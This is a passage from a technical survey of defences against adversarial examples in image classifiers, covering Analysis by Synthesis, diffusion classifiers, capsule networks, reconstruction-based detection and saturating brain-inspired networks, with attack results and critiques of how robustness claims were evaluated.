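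An encoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could fool it. ABS therefore uses the encoders only in training. To classify an image $x$, it searches for the best code directly, for each class $c$:

1. Try 8,000 random codes and keep the one that explains the image best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Give the class the resulting score,

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big( -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \Big) + \text{constant},$$

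where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder draws from the code $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how much a mismatch counts.

ABS picks the class with the highest score. The first term penalises unusual codes. The second is a squared distance, as in an RBF unit, but its centre can be any image the decoder can produce rather than a fixed point. When ABS turns the scores into probabilities, it adds a small constant for every class, so its confidence spreads evenly over the ten digits if none of them fits.

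The use of distances also gives a lower bound on the change an attacker needs. Suppose the best drawing from the correct decoder lies at a distance $r$ from the image, and the closest drawing from any wrong decoder lies at a distance $d$. As with fixed centres, a change of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$ alters each distance by at most $\varepsilon$. Leaving aside the penalty on codes, the label is safe if

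$$\varepsilon < \frac{d-r}{2} .$$

With $r = 2$ and $d = 5$, no change shorter than 1.5 can alter the answer. The penalty lowers the bound by $\sigma^2\|z\|_2^2 / \big(2(d+r)\big)$, where $z$ is the correct class's code.

On the MNIST test set, the bound averaged 0.690. Schott and colleagues compare this with an average guarantee of 0.48 from earlier work on a network with 99% accuracy. But their bound is valid only if $d$ is the true minimum over all codes, and a search by sampling and gradient descent may miss a code that gives a smaller distance. They argue that the search is reliable because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions. This makes 0.690 a well-supported estimate, though weaker than a certificate from interval propagation.

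### Results in three norms

Schott and colleagues attacked ABS, four other classifiers, and Binary ABS, a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white. They measured the size of each change with the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and with $\ell_0$, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changes. For every image, they kept the smallest successful change from any attack. The table gives the median size of that change, with the accuracy at a fixed budget in brackets.

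| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_2$ (budget 1.5) | $\ell_\infty$ (budget 0.3) | $\ell_0$ (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 (53%) | 0.19 (22%) | 10 (34%) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
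| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |

The adversarially trained network is the one by Mądry and colleagues, trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. Its resistance hardly carried over to the other norms. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, fewer than for the ordinary network.

ABS was clearly the best under $\ell_2$ changes, and ABS and Binary ABS both did far better than the rest under $\ell_0$ changes. Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art resistance in all three norms, but no single classifier achieved this. ABS kept only 8% accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Binary ABS did well at that budget, but its median $\ell_2$ change of 1.3 was barely above the ordinary network's 1.1. The comparison at 0.3 also favours the network trained at exactly that budget, and Schott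 and colleagues point out that Binary ABS would have been well ahead at 0.35.

The altered images also count in favour of ABS. Many of those that fooled it look like something between two digits, so a person might hesitate too. Fooling the adversarially trained network also required visible changes, but they made little sense as digits.

The reliability of the ABS figures depends on the strength of the attacks. The search over codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated gradients numerically, transferred adversarial inputs from other networks and used attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS, which repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards a drawing of the most probable wrong digit. This attack by itself left ABS with 85% accuracy at the $\ell_2$ budget. The Boundary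 Attack, a general method that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, left 83%. An attack designed for one defence should normally beat a general one, so a better attack tailored to ABS may well exist.

The Boundary Attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 37%, whereas every gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack left it at 88% or higher.

### Why rounding pixels works on MNIST

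The second row of the table describes an ordinary network with one extra step, which sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. That step alone raised accuracy at the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 from 0% to 64%.

Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 works because most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding returns it to 0. A change of that size can only push pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across the 0.5 threshold, and these are mostly at the edges of strokes. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, no change below 0.5 would have any effect.

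Rounding gives no such protection in the $\ell_2$ norm. Moving a black pixel just past the threshold changes the image by a distance of 0.5, so an attacker limited to a distance of 1.5 can flip nine of them. In this norm, the network with rounding did slightly worse than the one without it.

Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on MNIST performs "not much better than simple input binarization". The two are level at 0.34 by median $\ell_\infty$ change, but adversarial training leads by 88% to 64% at the budget of 0.3, so the conclusion is somewhat too strong. Even so, any new architecture that reports $\ell_\infty$ resistance on MNIST should be compared with this trivial defense, and most of the RBF networks were not. Photographs have no equivalent defense because their pixels take every value between 0 and 1, so many lie close to any threshold.

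### From digits to photographs

In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. In 2020, Ju and Wagner proposed E-ABS, an extension for more complex images.

Fetaya and colleagues investigated why photographs are so much harder. They used flow models, invertible networks that calculate the exact probability of an image. Training one to maximise the probability of the images in each class gave 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Putting extra weight on classification raised accuracy to 99.3% and 84.0%.

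They explain the problem by treating a generative model as a way of compressing images. A better model needs fewer bits to store an image. Their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, or more than 10,000 bits per image. Knowing which of ten classes the image belongs to can save at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. A model can therefore do very well on its training objective while learning almost nothing about the classes.

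For the same reason, an image does not look unusual under the wrong label. A classifier assigns 99.999% probability to the right class if the image is a million times as probable under that class as under any other. That is a difference of 20 bits in log probability, far less than the normal variation between photographs.

They then attacked the models, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and the altered image was probable enough for the model to accept. The Boundary Attack, adapted to meet both conditions, never succeeded on MNIST within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on every image within a distance of only 0.13. An adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients, succeeded only 3% to 6% of the time on CIFAR-10.

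Even the MNIST result depended on rejecting suspicious images. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the MNIST classifier every time, but the model rejected nearly all the altered digits. After Fetaya and colleagues adapted the attack, 14% to 17% of the altered digits got past both checks.

To see why the two datasets differ, Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended pairs of images from different classes. Blends of two digits quickly became improbable, and the model accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. With CIFAR-10 photographs, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of genuine test photographs. On average, it rated the blends as more probable than the original photographs. An attacker could therefore move from one CIFAR-10 class to another using only images that the model accepts.

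They blamed variation unrelated to the class. Most MNIST pixels are easy to predict once the digit is known, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat is little help in predicting the cat's pose or the background. To test this explanation, they replaced the black background of MNIST digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now treated blends as the CIFAR-10 model did. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the difficulty must have come from modelling the background.

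### Why a good model guarantees nothing

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that no general guarantee is possible, even for a generative model that is almost perfect. Their counterexample uses points in a space of many dimensions:

- Points of class 0 nearly always lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and very rarely inside the ball.
- Points of class 1 nearly always lie in a separate shell farther out, and even more rarely inside the ball.
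- The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the thin shell together.

In high dimensions, this error is almost undetectable because nearly all the volume is in the shell. With 784 dimensions and a shell 0.1 thick, the ball contains about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ of the total volume. Suppose that one in ten thousand class 0 points and one in ten million class 1 points actually lie inside the ball. A point there is a thousand times more likely to be class 0, but the model assigns nearly all the probability to class 1.

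Almost half of all data points lie in the thin shell, and an attacker can move any of them into the ball with a change of at most 0.1. The model then assigns the point the wrong label and a higher probability than before, so a check for improbable inputs won't catch it. Real images may not have this geometry, but the proof shows that a model's quality alone doesn't guarantee resistance.

### A generative classifier that relied on its label term

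Li and colleagues also used variational autoencoders in their classifier, which they reported was more robust than discriminative networks. For each class, an encoder generates ten random codes. One decoder reconstructs the image from each code, and a second predicts the label. The class score combines the error in the reconstructed image, the error in the predicted label and two terms for how probable the code is. For CIFAR-10, the classifier works on features from an ordinary pre-trained network instead of pixels.

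*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined this defense. The evaluators were suspicious because the original attacks had not reduced accuracy to zero even at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 on MNIST, which is too large for any classifier to withstand. Adding random changes a few thousand times brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. The random codes made the scores so noisy that the classifier got an unaltered digit wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

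To build a more reliable attack, they compared the four terms across classes and found that only the label error differed much. They ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 codes to reduce the noise, and accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST (at 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255). Adding a check for unusual class probabilities did not help on CIFAR-10. Altering an image so that its pre-trained features matched those of an image from another class defeated both the classifier and the check every time.

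The reconstruction had almost no influence on the label, although it was supposed to provide resistance. This fits Fetaya and colleagues' calculation that the class accounts for only a few bits of an image. ABS has no separate label decoder, so the same attack does not apply to it directly. The evaluators did not settle whether their methods would work on ABS.

JEM trains a single network as both a classifier and an image generator. Its designers also claimed resistance comparable to that of adversarial training, according to *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.11% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

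### Diffusion classifiers

Much better image generators have since revived the idea. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and by doing so repeatedly it can turn pure noise into a picture. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used one as a classifier:

1. Mix the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ at noise level $t$, which gives $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise.
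2. Give the network $x_t$ and a class $y$, and let it predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared error of the prediction, and average it over all noise levels.
4. Repeat for every class, and choose the one with the smallest average error.

A network given the label "cat" should remove noise from a picture of a cat more accurately than one given the label "dog". More formally, minus the average error is a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$, up to a small constant. Putting this bound in place of the true value in Bayes' rule gives

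$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,[\,w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\,]\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,[\,w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|_2^2\,]\big)},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. If the average errors for three classes are 12, 14 and 15, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%.

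Chen and colleagues argue that a perfect diffusion model would make this classifier fully resistant. They derived the model with the smallest possible error on a given set of images, and the resulting classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack. But that set included both the training and test images, so the model has effectively memorised the test images with their labels. The classifier's scores depend on how close an image is to the stored images of each class, and a slightly altered test image is still closest to its own original. The result is therefore weak evidence of resistance on images the model has never seen.

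Their real diffusion classifier reached only 35.94% accuracy at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. They therefore added purification, which adjusts the image before classification. It takes five small steps to reduce the denoising error, computed without a class label, and changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 in total. The table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. StAdv is an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

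| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$) with generated images | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Purification, then an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| Purification, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

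The last row is the full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy of 75.67% is about the same as the 75.28% that Bunzel reports for the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench, but that model has higher clean accuracy.

Most of its $\ell_\infty$ resistance seems to come from purification, which gives an ordinary classifier 71.68%. Replacing that classifier with the generative one adds only four points. The evidence that the plain diffusion classifier resists attacks because of its structure is stronger in the $\ell_2$ norm, where it reaches 76.95% without any adversarial training. But modelling images well is evidently not enough for resistance, because a closely related classifier that Chen and colleagues also tested, which calculates the class likelihoods from a similar generator by integration, scored 0% under every attack.

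The StAdv column is doubtful. The plain diffusion classifier is exactly as accurate under this attack as on clean images, so the attack apparently had no effect, although $\ell_\infty$ changes fooled the same classifier on more than half the images. Chen and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones by more than 30 points on average across the three attacks. Without StAdv, its average lead over the adversarially trained network in the table shrinks from 34.5 points to 8.5.

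### The cost of a prediction and of an attack

A diffusion model commonly uses 1,000 noise levels. With ten classes, one prediction would take 10,000 passes through the network. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer so that it predicts the noise for all ten classes at once, which reduces this to 1,000. Using fewer noise levels hardly affects clean accuracy but considerably lowers accuracy under attack. According to *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a competing purification method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier needs several hundred times as much computation as that method.

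An attacker repeats this computation at every step, so a PGD attack with 100 steps would need about 100,000 forward passes and as many backward passes for one image. Purification makes the attack more demanding because it already uses gradients to adjust the image. Attacking through it requires gradients of gradients, and storing the intermediate results takes a great deal of memory.

Chen and colleagues could compute exact gradients only for a version with one purification step. For the full five-step version, they used an approximation called BPDA, which calculates the gradient as if purification returned the image unchanged. With one step, the exact attack left 69.53% accuracy and BPDA left 69.92%, so they concluded that BPDA was good enough. That may not hold for five steps, since the approximation ignores more of the calculation. Under the exact attack, the one-step classifier was slightly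 less resistant than the adversarially trained network, which kept 70.90% accuracy.

They also tried an attack that searches for misclassified images with a low denoising error, so that purification would not change them, but it was weaker than BPDA. They showed that the gradients vary little from one calculation to the next, which makes it unlikely that randomness alone was defeating the attacks.

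Chen and colleagues' own results on an earlier defence, DiffPure, are a reason for caution. DiffPure purifies an image by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. Its reported accuracy was 71.29% at 8/255, but they reduced this to 44.53% with exact gradients and a larger step size.

Outsiders need a lot of computing time to repeat such tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion-based purification defence. A first attempt with approximate gradients did no better than random noise. A second succeeded, but it processed only 16 images per day on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. At that rate, the 512 images that Chen and colleagues used would take one processor 32 days. RobustBench also provides no standard score for such defences.

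A search of preprints up to 2026 found no independent adaptive attack on the Robust Diffusion Classifier. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) tested a similar classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion and reports 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 81.18% in the $\ell_2$ norm, with a budget of 0.05 for both. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.05 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8, about 55 times the $\ell_2$ budget. An effective attack should lower accuracy far more with the larger budget, so the near-identical results suggest that the attack was not working properly.

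### A certified version

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that a diffusion classifier has a bounded Lipschitz constant. This bound alone gives only small certified radii. To get larger radii, they adapted the classifier to images that already contain Gaussian noise, as in randomised smoothing.

On CIFAR-10, a classifier built from an existing diffusion model, with no extra data, has reported certified accuracies of over 80% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. LipNeXt, trained with generated images, has certified accuracies of 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42, but it needs only one pass through the network per image.

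This is the best evidence that generative classifiers can resist attacks on photographs, but it covers only small $\ell_2$ changes. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees that the label stays the same under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 2.3/255, well below the 8/255 at which Chen and colleagues claimed 75.67% accuracy for the earlier classifier.

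## Capsule networks

A capsule network checks whether the parts of an object fit together, whereas a generative classifier checks whether a class could have produced the whole image. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) defined a capsule as a group of units that together describe one object or part. Each of their capsules outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the object is present and whose direction encodes its pose (properties such as position, size and angle).

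### How parts vote for a whole

Each capsule uses its own pose to predict the pose of every larger object it might belong to. These predictions serve as votes, and the capsule for a larger object becomes active when enough of its votes agree.

Suppose one capsule detects a left eye and another a mouth. The network has learned that the centre of a face lies 5 pixels to the right of the left eye and 8 below it, and 10 pixels above the mouth. If the eye is at (10, 30) and the mouth at (15, 12), both capsules predict a face centred at (15, 22), and the face capsule becomes active. If the face moves 7 pixels to the right, both predictions move to (22, 22) and still agree. But if only the mouth moves, to (27, 12), the mouth capsule's prediction is 12 pixels from the eye capsule's, and the face capsule stays inactive.

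Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018), in *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, gave each capsule a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate probability of being present. Part $i$ votes for whole $j$ with

$$V_{ij} = M_i W_{ij},$$

where $M_i$ is the part's pose and the learned matrix $W_{ij}$ describes how the part sits within the whole. A part may fit several wholes, so the network decides afresh for each image which votes count towards which whole. This process is called routing by agreement:

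1. Each part divides its vote equally among the possible wholes.
2. Each whole computes the weighted mean and spread of the votes it receives.
3. Each part shifts its weight towards the active wholes whose mean lies close to its vote.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3, normally for three rounds in all.

The probability that whole $j$ is present is then

$$a_j = \text{logistic}\Big(\lambda\big(\beta_a - \sum_h (\beta_u + \log \sigma_j^h)\sum_i R_{ij}\big)\Big),$$

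where $\sigma_j^h$ is the spread of the votes in dimension $h$, $R_{ij}$ is the weight of part $i$'s vote, and the other symbols are constants for a trained network. Tighter agreement means a smaller $\sigma$ and a higher probability. Step 3 weights each vote by a Gaussian function of its distance from a centre, much like an RBF unit, but the centre comes from the current image's votes instead of from training.

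The earlier method, dynamic routing, repeats a similar loop, giving more weight to votes that point in the same direction as the whole's output vector.

### Why agreement looked hard to forge

Many votes are unlikely to agree by chance. A pose matrix has 16 numbers. If an unrelated vote had a one in ten chance of matching the others on each number independently, it would match on all 16 with probability $10^{-16}$. An attacker who wants the network to detect a face would have to make many such votes agree, and altering a few pixels seems unlikely to do that.

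The capsules' votes all come from the same early convolutional layers, so an attacker can use a gradient to find how to move many of them at once instead of relying on chance agreement. The attacker can also break up the agreement for the correct class, which should be easier than creating agreement on a wrong class.

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) compared votes on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Most votes for the correct class pointed roughly the same way as that class's output vector on clean images, but on adversarial images most were nearly at right angles to it and so contributed almost nothing. The votes for the strongest wrong class also grew longer and received more weight on adversarial images.

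### The 2018 experiment

Hinton, Sabour and Frosst tested their capsule network on smallNORB, a set of greyscale stereo photographs of toys in five classes: animals, humans, aeroplanes, cars and trucks. It had 310,000 parameters and a test error of 1.8%. The convolutional network they compared it with had 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 5.2%.

They attacked both networks with FGSM and its iterative version, using each network's own gradients, and the capsule network was much less vulnerable to both attacks. Under FGSM, the convolutional network's accuracy fell well below the 20% expected from random guessing at an $\varepsilon$ as small as 0.2. The capsule network's accuracy never fell below that level, although this is a modest achievement at large values of $\varepsilon$, because random guessing would score 20% under any attack. The values of $\varepsilon$ are hard to compare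 with those on other datasets, since the networks received images rescaled to unit variance.

Hinton and colleagues checked whether vanishing gradients explained the result. The capsule network's gradients contained fewer zeros than the convolutional network's, though they were about 100 times smaller. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so small gradients do not weaken it. This rules out the simplest kind of gradient masking, but gradients that point in an unhelpful direction can still weaken the attack.

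The test with transferred attacks gives more reason for doubt. The capsule network resisted adversarial inputs built against a convolutional network no better than a second convolutional network did. A white-box attacker can use transferred inputs too, so a real advantage should appear against both transferred and gradient-based attacks. An advantage only against attacks that follow the capsule network's own gradients suggests that those gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial inputs.

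### Four attacks on four datasets

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, compared capsule networks that use dynamic routing with convolutional networks of almost identical clean accuracy. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). The table gives the average $\ell_2$ length of the changes each attack needed, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network.

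| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. The universal attack searches for a single change that, applied to many images, lowers accuracy below 50%.

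Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not more robust in general than convolutional networks. In their tests, the capsule networks appear more resistant on MNIST and less resistant on CIFAR-10, apart from a small lead there under the universal attack. On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN the result depends on the attack, and the DeepFool figures for these two datasets are suspect. DeepFool should need smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack, because it accepts any wrong label, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack had to produce a randomly chosen one. DeepFool did need smaller changes on every convolutional network, but it needed larger ones on three of the four capsule networks, so it probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

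The universal attack also made the capsule networks look more resistant than they were. The smaller universal changes that Michels and colleagues had computed for the convolutional networks also fooled the capsule networks. Under the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, the convolutional network was more resistant than the capsule network on every dataset except MNIST.

### Attacking the votes instead of the output

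Gu, Wu and Tresp suspected that routing was getting in the attacker's way. A gradient from the final output has to pass back through several rounds of routing, which they thought obscured the useful direction. Routing also makes each attack step slower. Their vote attack leaves it out:

1. Compute all the votes for each class.
2. Average them with equal weights, and use the length of the average as the class score.
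3. Run an ordinary attack such as PGD on these scores.
4. Give the altered image to the complete network, including routing.

They compared a capsule network that takes its parts from ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, with ResNet18 itself. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.

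| Attack | ResNet18 | Capsule network, output attacked | Capsule network, votes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.6% | 44.6% | 26.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.2% | 24.4% | 8.1% |
| PGD | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2% | 18.9% | 6.7% |

On SVHN, at a budget of 0.047, attacking the votes reduced accuracy under PGD from 34.8% to 8.1%.

The network's measured robustness depended heavily on the loss the attacker maximised. When Gu and colleagues computed a separate loss for each vote and averaged the losses, the CIFAR-10 network kept 43.3% accuracy under PGD, because a few strong votes dominated the gradient. With other objectives and the same budget, the attacker reduced the same network's accuracy to 17% or 5%.

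Even 4.8% may be too high, because adversarial inputs built against an ordinary ResNet18 fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time. Gu and colleagues declined to conclude from the remaining gap that capsule networks are more robust, since stronger attacks might close it and the capsule network also has more parameters.

Adversarial training removed most of the difference between capsule and convolutional networks. Under 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet18 kept 43.9% accuracy. The best capsule network, trained against attacks on both its output and its votes, kept 44.1%, but its accuracy on clean images was 3 points lower than ResNet18's. On SVHN, the capsule network kept 34.9% and ResNet18 kept 36.1%.

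Neither this study nor the one by Michels and colleagues tested attacks on the 2018 matrix capsules. The vote attack would need changes to work on these capsules because they represent presence separately from pose.

### Whether routing does the work

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) found in *RobCaps* that capsule networks withstood attacks better than a convolutional network of similar size, but that dynamic routing contributed little. If so, their robustness does not come from agreement between parts. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) reported in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* that routing and the learned transformations can reduce robustness, though they studied shifted, rotated and overlapping images rather than adversarial ones.

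Capsule networks may not learn parts and wholes. According to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), the expected hierarchy of parts does not emerge in training, and capsule networks have not worked beyond small datasets. Without that hierarchy, a capsule's vote is not clearly a prediction about an object, so the argument that votes are hard to forge is no longer supported.

Papers on newer capsule networks still report resistance to adversarial inputs. *OrthCaps* (2024) removes redundant capsules and reports 9% higher accuracy than the original capsule network under 40 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. *MSPCaps* (2025), which combines features at several scales, was tested with FGSM and ten steps of its iterative version. Its large network stayed accurate as the budget grew, but its small one was less accurate than the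 original capsule network at budgets above 0.01. In both cases the designers tested their own networks, and they used general-purpose attacks, which had made the network that Gu, Wu and Tresp tested look much more resistant than it was.

### Detecting attacks by redrawing the image

Hinton's group also tried to detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, presented this as a remedy for capsule networks' weakness against transferred attacks. Their method uses a second network that redraws the image from the pose of the winning capsule alone. If an attack makes a 4 register as a 3, the redrawn image should look more like a 3 than the input does. The detector flags an image $x$ when

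$$\|r(v_{\text{win}}) - x\|_2 > \theta,$$

where $r(v_{\text{win}})$ is the redrawn image. They set $\theta$ so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. Unlike Analysis by Synthesis, which searches for the best drawing for every class, this method classifies first and draws once.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the detector more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. On MNIST, PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of images, and the detector caught every one. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it on all images and escaped detection on 19%.

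They then built an attack on the detector itself. Each iteration takes one step to increase the classifier's error and another to bring the redrawn image closer to the input. The table gives the share of attacked images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The convolutional network in the last column uses the same kind of detector.

| Dataset | Capsule network, chosen wrong class | Capsule network, any wrong class | Convolutional network, any wrong class |
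|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33.7% | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 29.8% | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 79.2% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The capsule network did better throughout, but on SVHN the detector was almost useless against an attacker who would accept any wrong class. Qin and colleagues pointed out that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of visual similarity for complex images. They also thought it was a mistake to reconstruct a whole photograph from a description of one object, because the background is unrelated to the class.

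In tests by Gu, Wu and Tresp, adding the vote attack raised the rate of successful, undetected attacks from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Deflection

Some of the attacks that escaped detection had turned the image into something that looked like the wrong class, so the classifier's answer was no longer really a mistake. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, called this deflection and designed a system to encourage it. The system flags an image if it fails any of three tests:

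- The image redrawn from the winning capsule must be close to the input.
- No other class's capsule may produce a closer one.
- The network must give the redrawn image the same label as the input.

They also trained the network to pass the third test on clean images. Their attack on the system, CC-PGD, alternates between fooling the classifier and fooling the detectors. On SVHN, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, ordinary PGD produced the chosen wrong class 96.0% of the time and CC-PGD 69.0%, so the attack succeeded less often when it also had to evade the detectors. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, 28.9% of CC-PGD attacks succeeded undetected when the system wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. Two earlier detectors had missed about 98% of attacks designed for them.

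The 28.9% figure is probably too low as a measure of the risk. CC-PGD had to produce a particular wrong class, and in the 2019 tests on Fashion-MNIST, allowing any wrong class had more than doubled the share of undetected successes. The chosen version of CC-PGD also did not target the second test, because targeting it weakened the attack. Gu, Wu and Tresp used their vote attack only against the earlier single-threshold detector.

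To test for deflection, Qin and colleagues showed each of 1,500 SVHN images to five people. The attacker's chosen digit was what people saw in 69.7% of the transferred attacks that fooled the capsule system undetected, compared with 14.3% of the successful transferred attacks on a convolutional network. This comparison favours the capsule system because only its images had passed the detectors, which select for images that resemble the predicted class. White-box attacks on the capsule system also resembled the chosen digit less often than transferred ones.

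The strength of this evidence also depends on the attack's budget, the amount it may change each pixel. In the 2018 images that first suggested the effect, Frosst and colleagues allowed 100 steps of 0.01, enough to turn a black pixel white. Later results at smaller budgets are more convincing, and Gu, Wu and Tresp also saw some SVHN digits change into the chosen digit at 12/255. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images did not reliably resemble the chosen class, although Qin and colleagues could pick out one deflected example for each class at 25/255, three times the usual budget.

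## Networks modelled on the brain

The changes that fool a neural network rarely alter what a person sees. This suggests that the brain processes images differently from networks, and researchers have copied several features of the brain in the hope of making networks as resistant. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, argued that the brain's resistance is unlikely to come from adversarial training, since it is unclear whether biological circuits ever search for their own adversarial inputs.

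However, people have faced easier tests than networks have. An attacker can compute a network's gradients but not a person's, so people have mostly seen changes designed to fool something else. Networks also do well against such changes, as Mądry and colleagues' transfer attacks showed. Nobody knows how well human vision would withstand a white-box attack.

### Saturating networks

A biological neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. Nayebi and Ganguli point out that switch-like processes in the dendrites limit a neuron to adding up tens to hundreds of inputs linearly. If adversarial inputs work through the sum of many tiny changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, this limit should reduce their effect.

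Nayebi and Ganguli did not imitate dendrites directly. Instead, they trained networks whose units behave like switches. A sigmoid unit turns its input $h$ into an output $\sigma(h)$ between 0 and 1, and the slope of this function is $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$. The slope is 0.25 at $h = 0$ but only 0.000045 at $h = 10$, so a unit that is almost fully on or off barely reacts to small changes. They added this slope, summed over all units, to the training loss:

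$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \sigma(h_i^l)\big(1-\sigma(h_i^l)\big).$$

Training then pushes every unit towards one end of its range, a state called saturation. For ReLU units, the penalty is $\max(0,h)$, which pushes them towards zero.

The table gives accuracy on MNIST, first on clean digits and then under FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Saturated |
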